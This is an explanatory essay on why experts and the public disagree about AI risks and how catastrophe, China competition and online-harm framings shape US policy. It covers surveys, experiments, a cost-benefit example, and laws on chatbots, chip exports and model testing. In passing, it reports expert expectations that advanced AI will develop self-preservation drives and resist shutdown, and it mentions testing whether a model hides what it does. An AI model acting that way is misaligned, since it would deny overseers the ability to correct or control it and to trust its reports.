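To estimate the chance of an unprecedented event, people have to decide what it resembles. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The worried group started from what happened to other animals when humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both patterns are real, but nobody has data that show whether advanced AI is more like electricity or the arrival of humans, and the comparison people choose largely determines their estimate. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

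Severin Field found a related division among AI experts in 2025. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers fell into two clusters.

Respondents' views formed two clusters. In one, people saw AI as a controllable tool. Those who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, people saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster.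 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also asked how well respondents knew eight technical concepts, four of them from AI safety. These are the shares who had never heard of a safety concept or had only heard of it:

| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
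|---|---|---|
| **AI alignment problem** | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| **Scalable oversight** | Supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| **Instrumental convergence** | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| **Coherent extrapolated volition** | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

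People who knew ideas from AI safety research tended to worry more about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't. Field suggests that some scepticism about the risks comes from not knowing the research.

Some people probably dismiss catastrophic risks because they don't know the basic ideas of AI safety, but this explains little of the disagreement. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most barely knew the term for that idea, so some had evidently picked it up elsewhere. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried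 have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers also had gaps in their knowledge, and knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine learning methods.

Field then gave each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

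A live event at Harvard led more newcomers than self-described experts to raise their estimates of AI risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience before and after a talk by Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI. Kestin put counterarguments to him on stage. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

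These people had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Even so, the contrast with Field's experts is plausible, because someone who has already heard an argument and made up their mind has little reason to change it when they hear the argument again. The Harvard survey also weakens the idea that knowledge alone produces worry, because before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as newcomers.

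### Trust in governments, foreign and domestic

China's AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI. Someone who thinks the Communist Party means what it publishes will take this as a sign that Beijing isn't racing to superintelligence, but someone who thinks the Party would hide such a race would expect it to leave AGI out whether or not it was racing, so the document can't change their mind.

People also disagree because they view the rivalry between the United States and China differently. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the answer depends partly on whether people believe AI will be a weapon more important than the atomic bomb. It also depends on whether they think the two countries are in a struggle for survival, as in the Second World War, or a long contest for advantage, as in the cold war. It would have mattered enormously if Nazi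 Germany had built the bomb first, but coming second mattered less in the cold war.

Trust in institutions at home divides people similarly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Some forecasters expected such events to prompt protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who trusts governments less could accept the same forecast but not expect them to act in time.

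Distrust can also be a reason to oppose strong action on AI. The median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. A person who fears this for their own country will hesitate to give its government new powers over AI, even to prevent a catastrophe.

### Values, jobs and colleagues

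That hesitation is partly a matter of values. An inspection system strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI might also let officials watch much of what people do with computers. Two people could agree on how much the system would reduce the risk and still disagree about whether the reduction was worth the loss of liberty. They could also disagree about how much to sacrifice now for people who haven't been born.

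Karger and colleagues offer some evidence that people with similar forecasts can prefer very different policies. The American public and the economists they surveyed made only modestly different forecasts of economic growth and labour force participation. But 57.1% of the public wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job, compared with 13.7% of economists, even though the economists expected the guarantee to raise participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey. The economists may have objected to its cost or doubted that officials could run it, so differences in values may not explain the whole gap.

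Professional background explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute compared how computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists answered questions about AI progress, two groups at a time. The experts disagreed a great deal, but mostly within their own professions. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

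Specialism within AI seems to matter more. On a 1-to-5 scale, where 5 means strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers Field surveyed averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, and people often enter their field because they are already worried, so the job may not have caused the view. Money can also influence people, as AI companies' use of the China race suggests, but these comparisons don't measure how much.

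Colleagues also influence what people believe. Both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that important new information had emerged. That is a sensible way to learn, but if everyone waits for their colleagues to change their minds first, the whole group could be slow to do so.

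### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how these differences affect priorities. **All the numbers here are invented.** Suppose one unit of effort is $100 million of spending, and that we can convert misery, lost freedom and other harms into an equivalent number of deaths. The benefit of one unit is the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size and by the share of the risk that the unit removes. Over the next ten years:

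| Risk | Probability | Deaths or equivalent | Share removed by one unit | Deaths prevented by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Online harms** | 100% | 300,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
| **Chinese lead** | 10% | 8 million | 0.2% | 1,600 |
| **Catastrophe** | 1% | 1 billion | 0.01% | 1,000 |

Online harms rank first because they are certain and relatively easy to reduce. If only the probability of catastrophe rises, catastrophe ties with a Chinese lead at 1.6% and with online harms at 3%. At 5%, it clearly ranks first, with 5,000 deaths prevented.

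Tractability, meaning how much difference effort makes, can have the same effect. If the probability is back at 1% but researchers find a method that lets one unit remove 0.05% of the risk of catastrophe instead of 0.01%, the benefit again rises to 5,000. If nobody knows how to reduce the risk, the benefit is zero, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

A longer time horizon is more complicated, because the risks don't all grow at the same rate. Suppose we count harms over thirty years instead of ten, and over that period the chance of a Chinese lead is 20% and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If people adapt to online harms after the first decade, catastrophe comes first and online harms come last. If online harms continue at the same rate, they stay first:

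| | Online harms | Chinese lead | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting numbers** | 3,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| **5% chance of catastrophe** | 3,000 | 1,600 | 5,000 |
| **More tractable catastrophe** | 3,000 | 1,600 | 5,000 |
| **Thirty years, online harms fade** | 3,000 | 3,200 | 6,000 |
| **Thirty years, online harms continue** | 9,000 | 3,200 | 6,000 |

We can't use arithmetic to decide which estimates to start from. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried forecasters' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. A gap that wide is enough to move catastrophe from last to first in a ranking of AI risks.

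It also can't settle questions of value, such as how many years of depression, or of life under a dictatorship, are as bad as a death, and whether future people count. The invented catastrophe kills a billion people, and the survivors can recover. If it killed all 8.2 billion, the benefit of one unit would be 8,200 at the original probability of 1%, and counting the generations who would never be born could make that many times larger. People who regard some liberties as rights may refuse to trade them against deaths at all.

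The table also treats the risks as separate, but work on one can make another worse. Suppose each unit spent on staying ahead of China also raised the chance of catastrophe by two in a million, from 1% to 1.0002%. That would add 2,000 expected deaths, more than the 1,600 that the unit prevents. Nobody could measure such a small change, so we can't tell from the calculation whether that money does good or harm.

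### Choosing the next hour of work

The largest risk isn't always the best one to work on. In the first table, the expected toll is 10 million deaths from catastrophe, 800,000 from a Chinese lead and 300,000 from online harms, but one unit of effort does the most good against online harms and the least against catastrophe. Two people could argue about which risk is "biggest" or "most important" without noticing that one means the expected toll and the other means the value of extra effort.

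People who assign very different probabilities to an AI catastrophe can want the same policy. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high".

Even two people who agree on every number in the table may sensibly choose different work. A child psychologist can probably do more about chatbots and teenagers than about the security of AI laboratories, and the reverse is true of a computer-security engineer. What others are already doing also matters, which may be why the AI safety leaders, despite their alarm, didn't want more spent on misaligned AI. Deadlines matter too, so a legislator who thinks extinction is the greatest danger may still work today on a child-safety bill if the vote is tomorrow.

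## Does attention to one risk take attention from the others?

A legislator who works on a child-safety bill today has less time for extinction risk. Critics of extinction warnings worry about the opposite, that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. In June 2023, a few weeks after scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). A committee of Britain's House of Lords also said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. El Louadi quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, telling a conference in November 2025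 that "AI is already killing us today". She blamed lost jobs, surveillance, false information and the power held by a few companies.

The argument that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms can mean at least four things. The warnings might make people worry less about those harms, displace news coverage of them, draw money away from work on them, or lead legislators to neglect them. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. For example, people can worry about extinction without worrying less about present harms, but money a foundation spends on one is no longer available for the other.

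People and institutions have limited attention, which is the usual reason for expecting concern about extinction to distract from other AI risks. But the attention given to extinction could instead come from subjects unrelated to AI. Someone who reads an article about rogue AI might otherwise have read about deepfakes, or about football.

### What people worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly divided each sample into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. The second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation,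 the third about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they happened. The extinction headlines did what one would expect to fears of extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. The distraction argument predicts that they would also lower the ratings of present harms. These were the changes:

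| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5)** | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| **Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10)** | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| **Impact if they happened (1 to 10)** | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. Without a correction, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false positives on average. Only the fall of 0.42 favours the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment repeated the question and found no such fall.

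People also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to bias or job losses. They can't show what years of such headlines do, because participants answered after one brief reading. The ratings are also crude. Participants thought an existential catastrophe, if it happened, would have about as significant an impact as present harms, and it is hard to believe they would say so after thinking about it for long. Someone rating risks can also give every danger nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one vacancy has to choose between a specialist in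 discrimination and a specialist in biological weapons.

Hoes and Gilardi didn't test for the reverse effect, in which worry about present harms makes people care less about catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) suggests that such worry may make them care more. In one experiment, 38% of people who had learned about deceptive uses of AI in election campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development and use, versus 29% of the comparison group. A further experiment also found an increase. People can want to stop AI without fearing extinction, but learning about a present harm made them more willing to support a measure usually proposed to prevent catastrophe.

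### News, money and legislation

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who calls AI a normal technology, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was also wrong about groups that lobby governments, because campaigners on present harms and on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were reluctant to cooperate. His claim about lobbying is harder to establish, because researchers can't randomly assign which parliaments hear about extinction.

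Swoboda and colleagues tried to set out the institutional argument step by step. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI. The argument concludes that these effects together distract from the harm AI does today.

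Swoboda and colleagues found the causal links unproven. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. Some of that money could also go towards fixing present problems. The executives signed the extinction statement alongside many academics, politicians and members of civil society who had no commercial interest in AI. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the gap in the argument for themselves. The paper also counts Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who wanted attention to stay on current problems. A technology company can therefore benefit from dismissing talk of extinction as well as from encouraging it.

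News coverage gives the argument little support. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles that English-language outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and to sort the harms into the categories of MIT's risk database. Although the period included the extinction warnings of 2023, the largest category was socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes lost jobs, inequality and pollution.

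The category that covers overreliance and emotional dependence on chatbots received less attention. Attention to extinction may not be the reason, since most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide came later. Coverage also varied by country and by outlets' politics. Israeli and Indian outlets gave a much smaller share of their coverage to socioeconomic and environmental harm than outlets in the other four countries. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about those harms, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. Where Americans get their news may therefore affect which AI risk they think gets all the attention.

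Allaham and colleagues could download only about a sixth of the articles they had identified, and paywalls blocked many of the rest. Their totals also can't show whether one topic displaced another. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles on AI's dangers one year and 200 the next, and the share about present harms falls from 50% to 40%. The number about present harms still rises from 50 to 80. Something like this may have happened in 2023, when all kinds of interest in AI were growing fast. Google searches for well-known critics of present harms, and for their organisations, were generally about as common after that spring's extinction warnings as before.

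Grants to those organisations grew too. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Funding did not collapse in 2023, but the extinction statement may still have reduced it somewhat. Foundations take months to decide on grants, and nobody knows what they would have given without the statement.

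In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that prioritizing hypothetical existential harms diverts resources and legislative attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of that month, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.

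The AI Safety Summit, which Britain held the following month, is a better example for critics. Of its four round tables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That division of work is reasonable if those processes produce results. At the summit itself, though, discussion of extinction took up time that ministers could have spent on discrimination.

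### Does the race with China crowd out regulation?

People make a similar complaint about the race with China. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Now Institute says that industry and national-security figures use the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules.

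Concern about competition with China would crowd out other risks in a different way. People who fear extinction and people who fear deepfakes can both want stricter rules, even if they disagree about which to write first. But someone who believes that rules will let China win the AI race has a reason to oppose both, so this concern can block a law even when everyone is paying attention to the risk that the law addresses.

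It may have a similar effect in China. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but it describes a harm that studies of American opinion can't detect.

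No published experiment seems to have shown a random group of people a message about the AI race and then measured their support for regulating AI. The closest is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a January 2019 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research group. All the participants read that analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article urging America to invest heavily and stay ahead. Others read a warning from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. All of them then said whether they supported more spending on military AI and whether they supported cooperation with China, including common safety standards.

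The call to stay ahead barely changed people's answers. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing support for military spending. People also saw little conflict between the two policies, since their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). But the comparison group had also read about the arms race, so GovAI could not measure the effect of the race idea itself. Neither question was about rules for companies.

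In a newer study, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu told 199 Americans about a technology such as AI or electric cars and varied the kind of country that owned it. Participants wanted the government to encourage foreign technology less than American technology. This may suggest that rivalry increases support for restricting other countries' AI, but the study was a small pilot and didn't test a message about an AI race.

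America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who wanted AI developed as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33%, while the share who wanted limits fell from 66% to 50%, though it remained larger. This is the best evidence that talk of a race with China weakens support for regulation. But the poll had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from concern about China and how much came from asking people the same question twice, with a strong hint in between about the expected answer.

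Polls that present the trade-off more openly give similar results. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which a majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which 1,202 adults read arguments from both sides. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons convincing, including the argument that restraint could give America's enemies an advantage. Yet 74% favoured the treaty, so some respondents supported it despite finding arguments against it convincing.

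Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that only 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI, including 54% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 26% of adults under 30. More people thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%), although American companies have the better models. Politicians who warn that America might fall behind are therefore speaking to many people who think it already has. If the race does stop laws from passing, that is probably due more to legislators and lobbyists than to voters, most of whom still want the laws.

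### Messages that win support

Groups that want stricter rules have tested which AI risks mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried several themes on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They suggest existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the well-known warnings of 2023. In August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots, searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing.

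The Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which want the public to demand action on AI's risks, produced the study with the agency Blue State. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously, but they propose campaigning on everyday concerns to create political demand for measures that would also reduce the larger dangers. A message's popularity is not evidence that the danger is real or large, and a group looking for whatever alarms people most will probably find something. But the result counts against the distraction argument, because if extinction is the least effective theme, it is unlikely to stop people thinking about the others.

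Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found a way to make warnings of catastrophe more persuasive. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message. The firm ran two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. The late July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script instead described the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

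The script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before it came to Hugging Face and then to catastrophe. On this account, concern about one danger makes people readier to believe in the next. But Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for guardrails. It changed other parts of the script between the rounds and didn't test the same story in a different order, so the real incident involving Hugging Face may have been enough to persuade people. Participants in the July round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners may not need to convince people of the worst danger to win rules that address it.

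Concern about China didn't always displace concern about safety. Some conservative men objected that nothing would make China restrain itself if America regulated its own companies, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* combines the two concerns differently, arguing that Americans need a reason to trust AI before they will use it widely enough for the country to win the competition with China.

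### When concerns compete

*Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. An individual has no good reason not to. A legislature has a harder problem because its days and staff are limited, and it has so few must-pass bills that people fight over them. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, recount that Republican leaders twice tried and failed to attach a ban on state AI laws to such bills.

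Suppose a committee has time to finish only two of three AI bills before an election: one on chatbots for children, one on chip sales to China and one on safety tests for the most capable models. It would have to drop one even if every member thought all three problems were serious. The message tests suggest that voters would complain least if it dropped the bill on safety tests. So where concerns compete, catastrophe may be more likely to lose attention than to gain it, the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts. This is also a risk of campaigning on children and jobs, since a legislature could pass laws on those two issues and consider its work on AI done.

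One law can sometimes deal with several dangers. Toscano and Stone, who published their survey with a group that opposes the ban on state laws, asked American voters when AI companies should face large financial penalties. About 70% supported penalties if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and about as many did if an AI system gave instructions to a terrorist or went rogue and shut down a power plant. A general liability law could cover all three cases while taking up only one place on the legislative calendar. It would do less about the most extreme dangers, because nobody could sue after an extinction, and a court can't collect more than a company owns, so a disaster that cost far more than that would go mostly uncompensated.

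## Which policies does each framing favour, and where do they clash?

Most AI laws are narrower than a general liability law and address one kind of danger. People who put that danger first tend to propose the same few measures.

### Online harms: rules for products

Measures against online harms regulate products that people already use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a user might reasonably think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a child, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or for $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

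Age limits go further. In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act, a federal ban on AI companions for minors. To exclude children, a company has to check every user's age, so adults would also have to show identification or let software estimate their age from a photograph. Some privacy campaigners oppose age limits for this reason, even though they want tougher rules for technology companies in general.

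California's SB 942, a disclosure law, requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to "watermark" the images, audio and video their systems generate, according to a guide to state laws from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). A political campaign could avoid the watermark by using a smaller company's tool.

Other proposals would make it easier to sue AI companies. Since 1996 American law has largely protected platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own system, so the protection may not apply, but courts haven't settled the question. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a defective design as they can with a car.

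### Competition with China: chips, power and fewer rules

For a long time, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips because of American export controls could still rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

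The threshold for "significant" is low, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or less than 1% of the estimated computing power of the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so operators can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared buyers would pass them on to China. The department is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

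Other measures aim to speed up AI development and use in the United States. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to issue permits faster for data centres that would add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, published an AI strategy that ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Under the strategy, the armed forces are to start using new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

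The strategy applies that ranking to the whole department. The ranking is easy to defend for software that summarises maintenance records, where a mistake does little harm, but much harder to defend for software that chooses targets. People who want the military to move faster can still insist on fixed limits. In the survey of security officials by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 96%, including many who leaned towards speed on AI in general, thought that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

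### Catastrophe: tests, permission and bans

Laws aimed at catastrophic risk mostly apply before a model reaches the public. The mildest are transparency laws such as California's SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones with requirements similar to what companies already did had become law.

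A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that it would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

Tests matter more if somebody can act on a bad result. Three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of some unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that a company could challenge a block in court. Licensing would be stricter, because a company would have to wait for approval, as with a new medicine, rather than being free to release its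 model unless the government objects in time. Official delay would then cost the company money instead of exposing the public to risk.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

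### One measure, several reasons

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing the most capable models. Companies that take part give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a model to other trusted partners. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order as a turn towards caution by an administration that had first given companies a relatively free hand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). The Democratic senator Mark Warner also welcomed it, but complained in remarks quoted by Newsday that Trump was rebuilding something he had hastily dismantled.

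People can support this testing for different reasons. Those worried about China want to know whether a model can break into American power stations before a Chinese spy steals it, while those worried about loss of control want to know whether the model hides what it is doing. The order promises both "national security" and "global AI dominance". Of the security officials surveyed, 74% rated testing as effective against catastrophic risk, more than any other measure. International coordination came last.

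The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of consensus an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practice without agreeing on why it is right. Congress produced another in its defence law for 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* sets up a Pentagon committee to study how people can override AI systems and how adversaries might use AGI. Members who feared rogue AI and members who feared China could both vote for it. Campaigners build coalitions in the same way. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, the priorities of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and similar groups in late 2025 included child protection, national security and long-term risks from frontier models.

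Such a coalition is strongest while the measure is vague. Supporters of testing disagree about what should happen when a model fails, how long the review should take and who should see the results. An earlier draft of the June order gave the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump postponed signing that draft after objections from industry and his former adviser David Sacks, PPC Land reports.

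Supporters also disagree about secrecy. A detailed account of how a model can attack a computer network would help attackers, so security officials have a good reason to keep test results private. But parents and legislators can't judge a review they know nothing about. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the public must be able to oversee the government. The White House could meet both concerns by publishing its procedures and keeping the dangerous details secret.

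### Should Washington override state AI laws?

States have passed most American AI laws, and since 2025 Republicans in Congress have tried repeatedly to override them. The attempts have become narrower:

| Proposal | What it would override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget bill, May 2025** | Most state regulation of AI, for ten years | Passed the House; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
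| **Defence bill, late 2025** | Enforcement of state AI laws | Republican leaders dropped it |
| **Great American AI Act, June 2026** | State rules on developing AI models, for three years | Bipartisan draft for discussion |
| **Senate negotiations, September 2026** | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | No published text by mid-September |

The argument for an override relies heavily on competition with China. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters of the ten-year ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race. The White House has since argued more carefully, in the framework described by Biometric Update, that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. This argument has some merit, since a model trained in Texas can cause a disaster in Ohio.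 But Scott Alexander estimates that rules like SB 53 would shorten the American lead by a few days at most.

People who put online harms first have mostly opposed a federal override of state AI laws, because the states wrote the rules on chatbots and children while Congress was still debating them. The White House now says states should keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. The Great American AI Act, drafted by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, makes a similar concession. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it would spare state laws on companion chatbots but could override three state laws on frontier developers.

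That compromise could split the opponents of an override. Child-safety campaigners would keep most of the laws they already have, leaving people who fear catastrophe to defend the frontier laws alone. The split would not be complete, though, because the draft would also override part of California's watermarking law and replace it with voluntary standards, as Trahan's office acknowledges.

Many people who fear catastrophe would gladly accept federal rules in place of state ones if the federal rules were strong. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted a narrower override of state laws and stronger federal powers. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers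 of advanced AI.

The harm from a weak three-year override would depend on when the danger arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could accept it, because Congress could correct its mistake long before then. But if superintelligence arrives within a year, as Paul Christiano thinks it might, the override could last for the whole time that laws could help.

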